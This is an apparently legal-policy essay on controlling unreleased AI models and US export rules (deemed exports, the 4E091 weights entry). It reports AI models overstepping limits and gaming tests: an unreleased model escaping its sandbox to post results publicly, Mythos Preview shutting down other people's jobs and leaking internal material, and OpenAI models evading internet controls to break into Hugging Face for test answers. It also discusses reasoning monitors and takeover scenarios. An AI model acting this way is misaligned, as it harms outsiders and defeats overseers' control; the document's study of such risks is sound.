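# Legal control of dangerous AI models that are built but never released

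## Unreleased models and the people who can reach them

An unreleased model is an AI model that its developer has trained but not made available to customers or the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have such models, and their staff use them to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Most product law applies only once somebody sells or publishes something, so it can fail to cover a model that stays inside the company. A few legal mechanisms apply earlier. Export rules treat some exchanges with a foreign colleague as exports. Permit systems forbid people to hold certain pathogens or nuclear materials without a licence, even if they don't intend to sell them. Some secrecy laws cover knowledge that private researchers worked out independently. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have written reporting duties that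 cover, or arguably cover, a company's internal use of AI. In June 2026, a US order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that legal duties usually start late because AI law inherited assumptions from product regulation: that a company develops a product before putting it to use, that the danger comes from outside users, and that duties therefore begin at the point of sale. These assumptions fit AI models badly because a model can do useful or dangerous work for anyone with a login from the day it first runs.

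### What a developer holds after training

A training run mainly produces a set of files containing the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them has the working model, and a skilled team could write that code itself because it is fairly ordinary software. The company also knows how it trained the model, including which data to use, in what order and with which settings. Some of this knowledge is in documents, and much of it is in researchers' heads. Someone who has this knowledge but not the weights can't run the model immediately, but could train a similar one with enough computing power.

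A developer usually has several versions of a model. During training it saves snapshots, which are copies of the weights at successive points, and it makes variants for particular purposes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, has a "helpful only" version without safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026), the long report Anthropic published on the model's abilities and tests. A helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Labs keep one because testers learn little about whether a model could, for example, guide somebody through dangerous virology if it refuses to answer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic had three groups work on a virology protocol, one with the helpful-only Mythos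 Preview, one with an older Claude model and one without AI.

One configuration of a model can be released while another is not. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. The public gets Fable 5, whose safeguards block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues define "internal use" to include both unreleased models and public ones that staff run with extra abilities, wider access or weaker filters.

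### Three kinds of access

A person can copy the weights, prompt the model, or simply receive what it produced.

Copying the weights gives away the most control over a model. Anyone with a copy can run it unmonitored on their own machines and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Someone who prompts the model sends it a request and gets a response, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, filter them and close the account. Employees often have more access than customers. Kwon and Casper note that employees may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other internal systems, and that an internal research model might run code on company servers or start training runs. Even heavy use of a model does not give someone possession of its weights. When an early version of Mythos Preview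 got out of a test environment and onto the internet, Anthropic said the weights were on a separate system with much tighter security, and that the model had not shown it could reach them.

Access to a model's outputs is the easiest kind to overlook, since the person who receives them may never use the model or know which one produced them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. Staff had assigned an unreleased model to a public contest in training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and submitted the results to the contest's public page. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting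 entries cited it. As far as OpenAI's account shows, those entrants needed only the output to build on the model's work.

### Use inside the company, before release or instead of it

Most writers on the subject take their definition of internal deployment from Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The primer defines it as making a model available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, adds that this restriction can be temporary or permanent, and that the work can be anything from legal or personnel tasks to research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that the definition is too narrow. They would define internal deployment by the task, counting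 any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. Their definition is probably the better guide to where the risk lies, but Apollo Research's isolates the legal problem because it covers only the models that no rule about sales will reach.

The practice dates back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI used and tested internally for about six months before its public launch in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has since become shorter. They cite GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before release, though they concede that OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. In 2026, staff use before release looks routine. Pistillo collects statements from the companies' system cards indicating that employees worked with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before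 customers did. Anthropic's staff used successive snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late training.

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. It had not held such a review before wide internal use of any earlier model. On 7 April, it announced the model and said that it would not make it generally available. A limited set of partners got access for defensive security work. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, although its voluntary safety policy did not require it to.

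OpenAI has had similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company slowed work on an upcoming model because internal tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, and that it voluntarily told the White House. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level and announced plans to release it with stronger safeguards. Some models are never released, such as one that OpenAI (2026) described as an internal-only research prototype it had never intended for the public. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards in three stages, for research, internal deployment and external deployment, which treats use by staff as an ordinary stage for a model.

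Companies may also develop a commercial reason not to release their best models. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow reluctant to release a model that speeds up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. If that happens, the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell will widen.

### Harm without a release

Apollo Research identified three features of internal deployment that need attention. The models may run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers use. The company decides who may use them, from a few executives to the whole staff, and the users may include other AI systems. The company can also use the models for AI research.

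Like other valuable and dangerous property, an unreleased model can be stolen. A thief who copies the weights has a version outside the developer's control, and can remove its safety training or use it for research or attacks. Delaney and colleagues judge that an outside hacker would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. They worry more about employees and contractors, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal group. These insiders could misuse a model without stealing it. Someone with a login to a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, could ask it for help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. This argument is based on what insiders could do rather than on known disasters, and its strength depends on how many people can use the helpful-only version and whether anybody reads the logs.

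A model's outputs can be dangerous in themselves, even when everyone involved means well. While testing Astra before release, OpenAI's experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. If a file of these attacks leaked, it would do harm even if no one outside the company had a copy of Astra.

Automated AI research raises a slower problem. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code, and Charnock and colleagues cite a company figure that staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. A model used this way could plant flaws in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Apollo Research worries more about a loop in which each model helps to build a more capable one, faster than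 people can follow. The company, or a few people within it, could then gather enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed, and might even use AI to help carry out a coup against a government. The coup scenario is speculative, but companies already use unreleased models to build later ones.

The strongest evidence concerns models that act against their operators' wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's. In another, the model posted internal technical material on a public page. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

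OpenAI's case was worse because it harmed outsiders. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, several of its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was the research prototype that the company never meant to release, running with reduced safeguards. Nobody had sold the prototype, and no employee had told it to attack anyone. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

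A serious objection to restricting internal use is that it also helps developers find a model's faults. OpenAI cites the same long-running model that posted its contest entry on a public page. The company's standard tests had missed that kind of behaviour, but limited, monitored use by staff revealed it. OpenAI then suspended access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model, added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions, and restored limited access. In the following weeks it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards. Anthropic's automated tests also had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which Mythos Preview misbehaved. A law that kept staff away from a model until it had passed every test would leave customers to discover some of the worst faults.

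But the reply does not justify exempting internal testing. Such an exemption would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a safety evaluation that OpenAI ran without its usual protections to measure the models' full hacking ability.

### Five acts, and an invented lab

Lawmakers can regulate any of five acts: making, possessing, using, sharing or selling a model. Making a model means training it, and using it means running it. Possessing it means holding the weights, even if nobody ever uses them. Sharing it means giving another person the weights, a login or the outputs, even if that person is a colleague in the same office. Selling it, in the broad sense used here, means offering it to customers or the public, even as a free download.

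A company can make, possess, use, share or sell a model, and it can do some of these without the others. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated its prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, so it stopped using the model but still possessed it. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, used it for six weeks and then shared it with chosen partners, without putting it on general sale.

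Apollo Research found strict rules in chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation on how companies handle dangerous products before they reach the market, or regardless of whether they ever do. It also reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the EU, and concluded that some could already cover internal use, though often only if one reads "deploy" more broadly than "release to the public". It proposes, among other measures, tiers of access for staff, possibly with security clearances, and confidential reports to government before internal use begins.

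A hypothetical company, Larkmoor, helps distinguish the acts. It is a US firm with an office in San Francisco, servers in Oregon and a subsidiary in London. It has trained a model that is very good at biology and at breaking into computers, and has no plans to release the model. The following events happen in one week.

1. An engineer who is a US citizen uses the model to write code for Larkmoor's own systems. The model runs in Oregon, and she passes nothing to anyone outside the company.

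2. A researcher who is in the country on a work visa copies the weights to another Larkmoor machine for an experiment. His manager has approved it, and the files never leave the company's network.

3. The same researcher prompts the helpful-only version in a biology test. He asks questions that the ordinary version would refuse and grades the answers. This time he gets no weights, though he may well learn something about pathogens that he did not know before.

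4. A British colleague logs in from the London office. The weights stay in Oregon while her questions and the model's answers cross the Atlantic.

5. An evaluator from an outside testing firm spends several days trying to make the model misbehave, through an account that Larkmoor can close at any time. Anthropic made a similar arrangement for Mythos Preview, which it gave to several external groups, government organisations among them.

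6. An automated agent, which is a copy of the model with permission to act on its own, works through the night. It reads Larkmoor's training code, changes some of it, starts an experiment and hands the results to a second agent. No person reads any of the output, so it is hard to say who, apart from Larkmoor itself, has used the model, or whether anyone has received anything from it.

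## How sharing technology with a colleague becomes an export

During Larkmoor's week, a researcher on a work visa copies the model's weights from one company machine to another. If the weights count as technology or source code, US law can treat this as an export to the researcher's own country, known as a deemed export, even though the weights never leave the company's network.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Section 734.13 of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as sending something out of the country, but also as "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code "to a foreign person in the United States".

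The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), a review that the Commerce Secretary had ordered, explains that someone who learns something inside the country can readily take the knowledge abroad. Customs officers can't check for knowledge in a person's memory the way they check for goods.

To find out whether it needs a licence to share something with a colleague, a company has to answer seven questions.

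1. Is the item subject to the EAR?
2. Is it technology or source code?
3. Does it have a control number, or does an end-use rule apply?
4. Has anyone released it to the colleague?
5. Is the colleague a foreign person?
6. Which country counts as the colleague's own?
7. Does an export to that country need a licence, and does an exception apply?

### Technology, source code and control numbers

The EAR cover all items in the United States and all items of US origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions, so the chairs in Larkmoor's office are subject to them. Some exclusions are for items that another agency controls, such as weapons, which the State Department handles. BIS warns readers not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence. Most items subject to the EAR can go to most places without one.

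The regulations divide items into commodities (physical things), software and technology. Technology means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint, a manufacturing recipe or an engineer's explanation of either. Software can be source code, which programmers write and read, or object code, the translated version that the computer runs and people can barely read.

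The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee grouped object code with tangible items. A company can let a foreign colleague in the United States use a machine or a compiled program without making a deemed export, although explaining how the machine works may be one. This fits the rule's purpose, since a person can run a program for years without learning how it was built. Source code does show how a program was built, so BIS treats it like technology under this rule. The distinction is rough because a skilled engineer can work out part of a program's design from its object code. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export.

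How strictly BIS regulates an item depends on its control number. The BIS Commerce Control List has ten categories, from nuclear materials to spacecraft, each divided into five groups, according to the bureau's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. In the number 4D001, the 4 is the category for computers and the D is the group for software. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and seldom needs a licence.

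In January 2025, BIS added entry 4E091 to the list to cover the weights of some AI models, and placed it in the technology group. BIS never enforced the rule that created the entry, and formally withdrew that rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The withdrawal removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An AI company may still hold other code or technical information that is on the list.

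An item without a control number can also need a licence. End-use rules require one when, for example, a company knows that somebody will use the item in a missile or a biological weapon. BIS can also write to an individual company to say that it now needs a licence for particular exports.

### Published work and fundamental research

Even sensitive technology falls outside the EAR once it is public. Under section 734.7, technology or software counts as published when people can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. A manuscript sent to a journal or a foreign co-author also counts if the author intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it. The few exceptions include some encryption software and files ready to feed into a machine that makes guns.

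When BIS revised these definitions in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a loophole because a site could be obscure and a post could be brief. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) kept the exclusion anyway. Requiring a license for technology has little point when a foreign government can download it. But the effect is strange from a safety point of view, since a company stays under the rule while it guards a dangerous technique and frees itself by posting the technique online.

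The treatment of leaks is less clear. Another commenter said the definition did not seem to cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, and said other laws deal with such cases. If a thief put Larkmoor's code online, the company would be unwise to assume it could now show the code to anyone.

The exclusion for fundamental research dates from a 1985 presidential directive, which the Deemed Export Advisory Committee reprinted. The directive protected research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and contrasted it with proprietary research and industrial development. The current definition covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research at either a company or a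 university can qualify.

BIS explained in 2016 that the exclusion depends on the intention to publish. Researchers can let a sponsor check a paper for the sponsor's own confidential information, or hold it back briefly to protect a patent, and still keep the exclusion. They lose it if the institution decides to keep the results to itself. Under a note to section 734.8, once a company makes that decision, technology and software that would otherwise be subject to the EAR become subject to it again.

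So a developer that keeps a model secret can't rely on the exclusion, even if its staff do the same sort of work as a university department. If it published a paper on one of its training methods but kept the training code private, only the contents of the paper would be outside the EAR. If it later dropped its restrictions and left its researchers free to publish the code, the code could qualify from then on. The exclusion also covers only the results of research, so if Larkmoor gives a foreign researcher controlled code to use in an open project, that transfer can still be a deemed export.

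### What counts as a release

Under the EAR, a company can "release" technology or source code without putting a model on the market. Section 734.15 says a release occurs when "visual or other inspection" of an item reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing. A code review, an email or a conversation at a whiteboard can be enough.

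An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology. A visitor who walks past a machine doesn't usually learn how to build one, and BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology behind it. BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because by definition it reveals nothing. Some commenters asked BIS to add "actually" before "reveal" to make this explicit, but BIS thought the text was already clear.

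Suppose a foreign engineer's account at Larkmoor can open a folder of controlled source code. No release occurs until she opens a file and reads the code. Larkmoor would therefore want records of which files she opened, but it would be safer not to give her account that permission at all.

BIS kept the words "otherwise transferring" in the phrase "releasing or otherwise transferring" because it regards releases as only one kind of transfer. One could therefore argue that giving the engineer her own copy of the code is a deemed export even if she hasn't looked at it yet, though the 2016 explanation doesn't settle the point.

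BIS also decided that a person who uses a password to reach controlled technology is responsible for the release. A hacker who breaks into a database has caused the release and is liable even without knowing that the files were controlled, while the company that stored the data is an unwitting victim. Someone who gives another person a password or a decryption key needs permission only if they know that handing it over will result in an unlicensed release.

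Encryption can prevent a release. A foreign technician can maintain files that are properly encrypted from end to end without receiving the technology in them, as long as nobody gives the technician the key. To rely on this, a company must not intentionally store the files in certain countries, including China, which Morrison Foerster lists as being under a US arms embargo. It is less clear whether letting a foreign employee prompt a model, without any other access, counts as a release, since that seems to depend on what the model's answers reveal.

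### Who is foreign, and from where

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected refugee or asylee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance confirms that the rule does not cover naturalised citizens. Time spent in the country makes no difference, so an engineer who has worked in San Francisco on visas for ten years is still a foreign person.

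Under section 734.13, a deemed export is treated as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". A researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and a British citizen who then became a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese. If someone's status is unclear, a company can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. Before the 2016 revision, several commenters told BIS that it was hard to tell what permanent residency meant in other countries. BIS thought the concern was valid but considered the matter too complex to resolve in that rule.

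The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and their technical data, are stricter than the EAR. Under the *Export* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country where they are now a permanent resident. If an engineer was born an Iranian citizen and is now British, a company that shows her controlled technology exports it to Britain under the EAR. Under the ITAR, showing her technical data is an export to both Britain and Iran, even if she gave up her Iranian citizenship decades ago.

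The ITAR is also broader because performing a "defense service" for a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. The EAR does not regulate services, except in narrow cases such as help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons.

### Four people at one screen

Suppose Larkmoor has written source code for designing high-performance computers, with the control number 4D001, and keeps it secret. Exporting the code to China needs a licence, but exporting it to Britain does not. In practice, whether an export needs a licence depends on why BIS controls the item and on a chart that matches those reasons to countries. An engineer opens the code on a screen in San Francisco and explains it to four colleagues.

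| Colleague | Foreign person? | Country that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | None | No deemed export |
| Green-card holder, a citizen of China | No | None | No deemed export |
| British citizen on a work visa | Yes | Britain | Deemed export to Britain, no licence needed |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | China | Deemed export to China, licence needed beforehand |

All four have seen the same code. Two of them are Chinese citizens, but Larkmoor needs a licence for only one. If he gets a green card, Larkmoor can show him the code without a licence from that day on.

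Now suppose the British colleague was born in China and took British citizenship last year, giving up her Chinese citizenship. The EAR result doesn't change, because Britain is still her most recent country of citizenship. If she were looking at technical data controlled under the ITAR, China would count as well.

Larkmoor could have avoided the licence requirement by showing the group only the compiled program running, since object code is outside the rule, or by publishing the source code first. It might also have been able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to make certain exports without applying for a licence, as long as the exporter meets its conditions.

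### After the technology has left the country

If Larkmoor sends the code to its London subsidiary, that is an ordinary export, no matter who opens the file. The EAR still applies to the code in London. If the subsidiary shows it to an Indian colleague there, that may be a deemed reexport to India. There are exemptions, including one for long-term employees who are nationals only of certain close US allies.

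The regulations also cover in-country transfers, in which an item's "end use or end user" changes while the item stays in one foreign country. The London subsidiary would make such a transfer if it passed the code to another British company or began using the code for a different purpose. In either case, it would have to check whether it needed permission.

The rule on in-country transfers applies only in foreign countries because it protects a decision that BIS has already made about an export. As BIS explained in 2016, officials license the use described in the application, and they might have refused a different one. Without the rule, a buyer could name a harmless user to get the licence, then hand the item to someone else after it arrived. Inside the United States, Larkmoor has exported nothing and described no end use to BIS, so there is no earlier approval to protect.

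This leaves out changes in use, which matter a great deal for an unreleased model. A lab might train a model to help its programmers and then use it to find security flaws or design its own successor. That change could be an in-country transfer if the lab's London subsidiary made it with an item subject to the EAR, but it can't be one if it happens in San Francisco.

### The dispute over nationality

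The deemed export rule entered the regulations in March 1994, although officials had applied the idea earlier. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations; Transfers of Technology to Foreign Nationals* (1994), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), described the rule as the bureau's "longstanding interpretation". The bureau took no public comments first, partly because it believed the rule imposed no new control. The bureau also wanted to bring the EAR into line with the ITAR. The rule exempted green-card holders and protected individuals from the start. It referred to a person's "home country or countries", so more than one might count, but BIS later settled on the most recent.

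In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general criticized that test. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the worry was that people from sensitive countries could get technology without scrutiny if they had citizenship or permanent residency in a country that needed no licence. The inspector general proposed using country of birth instead. BIS asked for comments in 2005, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the response was almost entirely hostile. Many commenters feared that foreign students and researchers would conclude that American laboratories didn't want them. BIS dropped the proposal in May 2006, in *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements*.

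The inspector general had also questioned BIS's definition of "use" technology, which covered information about using equipment only if it included all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee pointed out that two people could each learn three of the six and together have them all without a licence. But most universities depended on this narrow definition, and the committee advised BIS to keep it if the rest of the system stayed as it was.

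The committee, under Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, reported in December 2007 that the whole system no longer served its purpose. It argued mainly that the United States had lost its lead in many fields, that foreign governments could get most controlled knowledge elsewhere, and that a country that isolated its own scientists would fall behind. The committee also doubted that many employers followed the rule, or even knew about it. Companies and universities filed only about 900 applications a year, and three companies had recently filed more than half of them. The government refused fewer than 1%.

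The committee thought the existing nationality test was superficial, and compared a person who grew up in Iran and had only recently become British with one who left Iran soon after birth. BIS treated the two alike, and a test based on country of birth would have too. The committee wanted officials to judge a person's probable loyalty from where they were born, everywhere they had lived and what they were doing now. It also wanted a much shorter list of controlled technologies, so that officials would have examined fewer technologies, but more thoroughly.

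Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* (2008) predicted a major overhaul. But the National Foreign Trade Council and eleven other business groups questioned whether the proposals were practical (NFTC, 2008). In May 2008, BIS asked for public comments on the shorter list and the broader test of nationality (*Record of Comments*). In 2016, it wrote a person's most recent citizenship or residency into the definition of a deemed export, where it remains.

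BIS probably chose the more workable test, although the critics were right that a passport, especially a new one, is weak evidence of loyalty. An employer can check a passport or a residence permit, but it can't reliably judge from an engineer's life history whom they would side with. Employers who tried would probably also suspect many people who had done nothing except leave a hostile country.

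### Sharing among US persons

The committee also noticed a larger gap. The deemed export rule exempts US citizens, yet they were involved in most of the export violations, of all types, that the committee knew of.

Section 734.18 explicitly provides that passing technology or software from one person in the United States to another is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. In 2016 BIS added that the means and route of the transmission make no difference. The sensitivity of the technology doesn't matter either, so two citizens in the same building could go on copying model weights to each other even if BIS gave the weights a control number again. Other parts of the EAR still apply to US persons who help with certain weapons programmes, or who hand something over knowing that the recipient will export it illegally.

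If Larkmoor assigned only citizens and green-card holders to its most dangerous model, they could copy the weights, rewrite the training code and remove the model's refusals without making a deemed export.

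## Which parts of a model export rules have tried to control

A company usually needs a licence for a deemed export only if what it shares is on the Commerce Control List. When Larkmoor's researcher on a work visa uses "the model", the company's lawyers therefore have to determine whether he received the weights, an answer, or the code and know-how behind the training. BIS has removed its entry for weights, but older entries arguably already cover some of a model's answers. The entries closest to training code concern the design of chips, computers and hacking tools.

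### Why BIS picked the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with exports of AI chips, but it also created the entry for weights, 4E091. BIS reasoned that a rival could often find a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and supporting code in public documents, or reverse-engineer them, more easily than it could train new weights. Without trained weights, a model produces nonsense. Training them takes thousands of advanced chips, which the same rule restricted. BIS also worried about leaks, because copies of leaked weights can spread and their safeguards are easier to remove.

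The rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. BIS wanted people abroad to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed somewhere secure. So 4E091 would have applied if Larkmoor had copied its weights to London, but it did not apply when the British colleague there logged in and asked questions.

### What 4E091 covered

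The entry covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, this was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry affected no existing model. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

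The count included fine-tuning as well as the main training run, but not collecting and sorting data. The entry gives an example for a very simple model. For each piece of data, training takes two operations per weight to run the data forward through the model, and four more on the way back to work out how to correct the weights. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. For one trillion weights and 20 trillion pieces of data, that comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold.

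BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the threshold by having a large secret model write the training data for a small one. If more than 10% of the small model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to the small model's count. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations that trained it. Suppose Larkmoor used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large unreleased model, had it write most of the data for a small one, and trained the small one with 4 × 10^25. The small model's own training would be well under the threshold, but its count would be at least 2.4 × 10^26.

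The entry covered unreleased models on the same terms as models on sale, and it treated helpful-only versions the same way. But a threshold based on training compute works badly when the worry is one dangerous skill. A specialised biology model trained with only 10^24 operations would have fallen outside the entry, however much it could reveal about pathogens.

The threshold could also rise. BIS saw no point in guarding closed models that were weaker than models anyone could download. The entry therefore left out any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced open-weight model. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, Larkmoor could freely export a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26. Another law firm's guide, ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, suggested that companies might find it very hard to classify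 their own models this way. They could ask BIS to do it instead.

### Models built on open weights

Open weights were outside the entry because the EAR do not cover published technology. BIS had also judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. But a company could download an open model, train it much further and keep the result secret. 4E091 covered such a derived model only if the company's added training went over a limit, which was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has the larger number.)

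The 25% is a share of the operations needed to match the most advanced open model, and ArentFox Schiff read the entry in much that way. Perkins Coie describe it as a share of the "total" training operations, which sounds like the derived model's own total. The two parts of the limit are equal when matching the open model would take 10^26 operations. The fixed number applies below that level, and the percentage applies above it.

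In the examples below, Larkmoor starts from the most advanced open model, and matching that model takes as many operations as its developer used.

| Operations behind the open model | 25% of that | Limit on added training | Larkmoor adds | Does 4E091 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | No |
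| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Each of the four derived models took more than 10^26 operations in total to train, so the entry would have covered all four if it had not treated open weights specially.

The misreading can change whether a model needs a licence. If Larkmoor added 2.6 × 10^25 operations to the smaller open model, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26, and 25% of that is 2.65 × 10^25. The added operations would fall just below a limit based on the derived model's own total. But the entry's wording sets the limit at 2.5 × 10^25, so the derived model would need a licence.

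### The exemption for employees

Exporting weights covered by 4E091 required a licence, whatever the destination. The requirement also applied to weights that a company had trained abroad, if it had used chips subject to US rules. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights under a licence exception, unless they were located in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For most other companies, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence.

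AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the amendments in an online collection of AI laws, sets out the conditions for using the exception. A company had to store the weights in a secure data centre, on machines that no other organisation used, with limits on how fast data could leave. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow one that the company had thoroughly reviewed. The company also had to vet people with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country.

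Larkmoor would have had to meet these conditions in London. The entry did not apply them to Larkmoor's servers in Oregon, because storing weights there is not an export.

Sharing weights with foreign staff in the United States could still have been a deemed export. But the licence requirement did "not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports for 'permanent regular employees'" of companies that had their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the favoured places. That list included the United States, so the exemption covered American labs.

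Suppose Larkmoor's researcher was an Indian citizen. When he copied the weights from one machine to another, Larkmoor would ordinarily have needed a licence under the worldwide requirement, because India was not a favoured country. But Larkmoor is a US company, so it needed none if he was a permanent regular employee. A British engineer in the San Francisco office of a company based in China would have needed a licence, because BIS gave more weight to the employer's headquarters than to the employee's citizenship.

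The exemption had limits. Interns, visiting academics and outside testers may not have counted as permanent regular employees. BIS separately controlled 4E091 exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea for anti-terrorism reasons. The exemption mentions only the worldwide requirement, so Larkmoor would probably still have needed a licence to share the weights with an Iranian citizen on its staff.

Exempting employees made some sense for weights. The deemed export rule is aimed at knowledge people carry in their heads, and the Indian researcher could not memorise a trillion numbers or learn much by looking at them. The main danger is that he might take the files to India, but that would be an ordinary export, which the exemption did not cover. This meant, however, that the law would apply only once the weights were leaving the country. Even if BIS had fully enforced 4E091, it would not have restricted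 most sharing inside American labs.

### How the weights came off the list

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May, and that it promised a replacement.

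The government's regulatory agenda soon listed a planned rule called the "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide". Baker Botts reported that it aimed to secure advanced chips and core US AI technology, which could have included model weights. Meanwhile, 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

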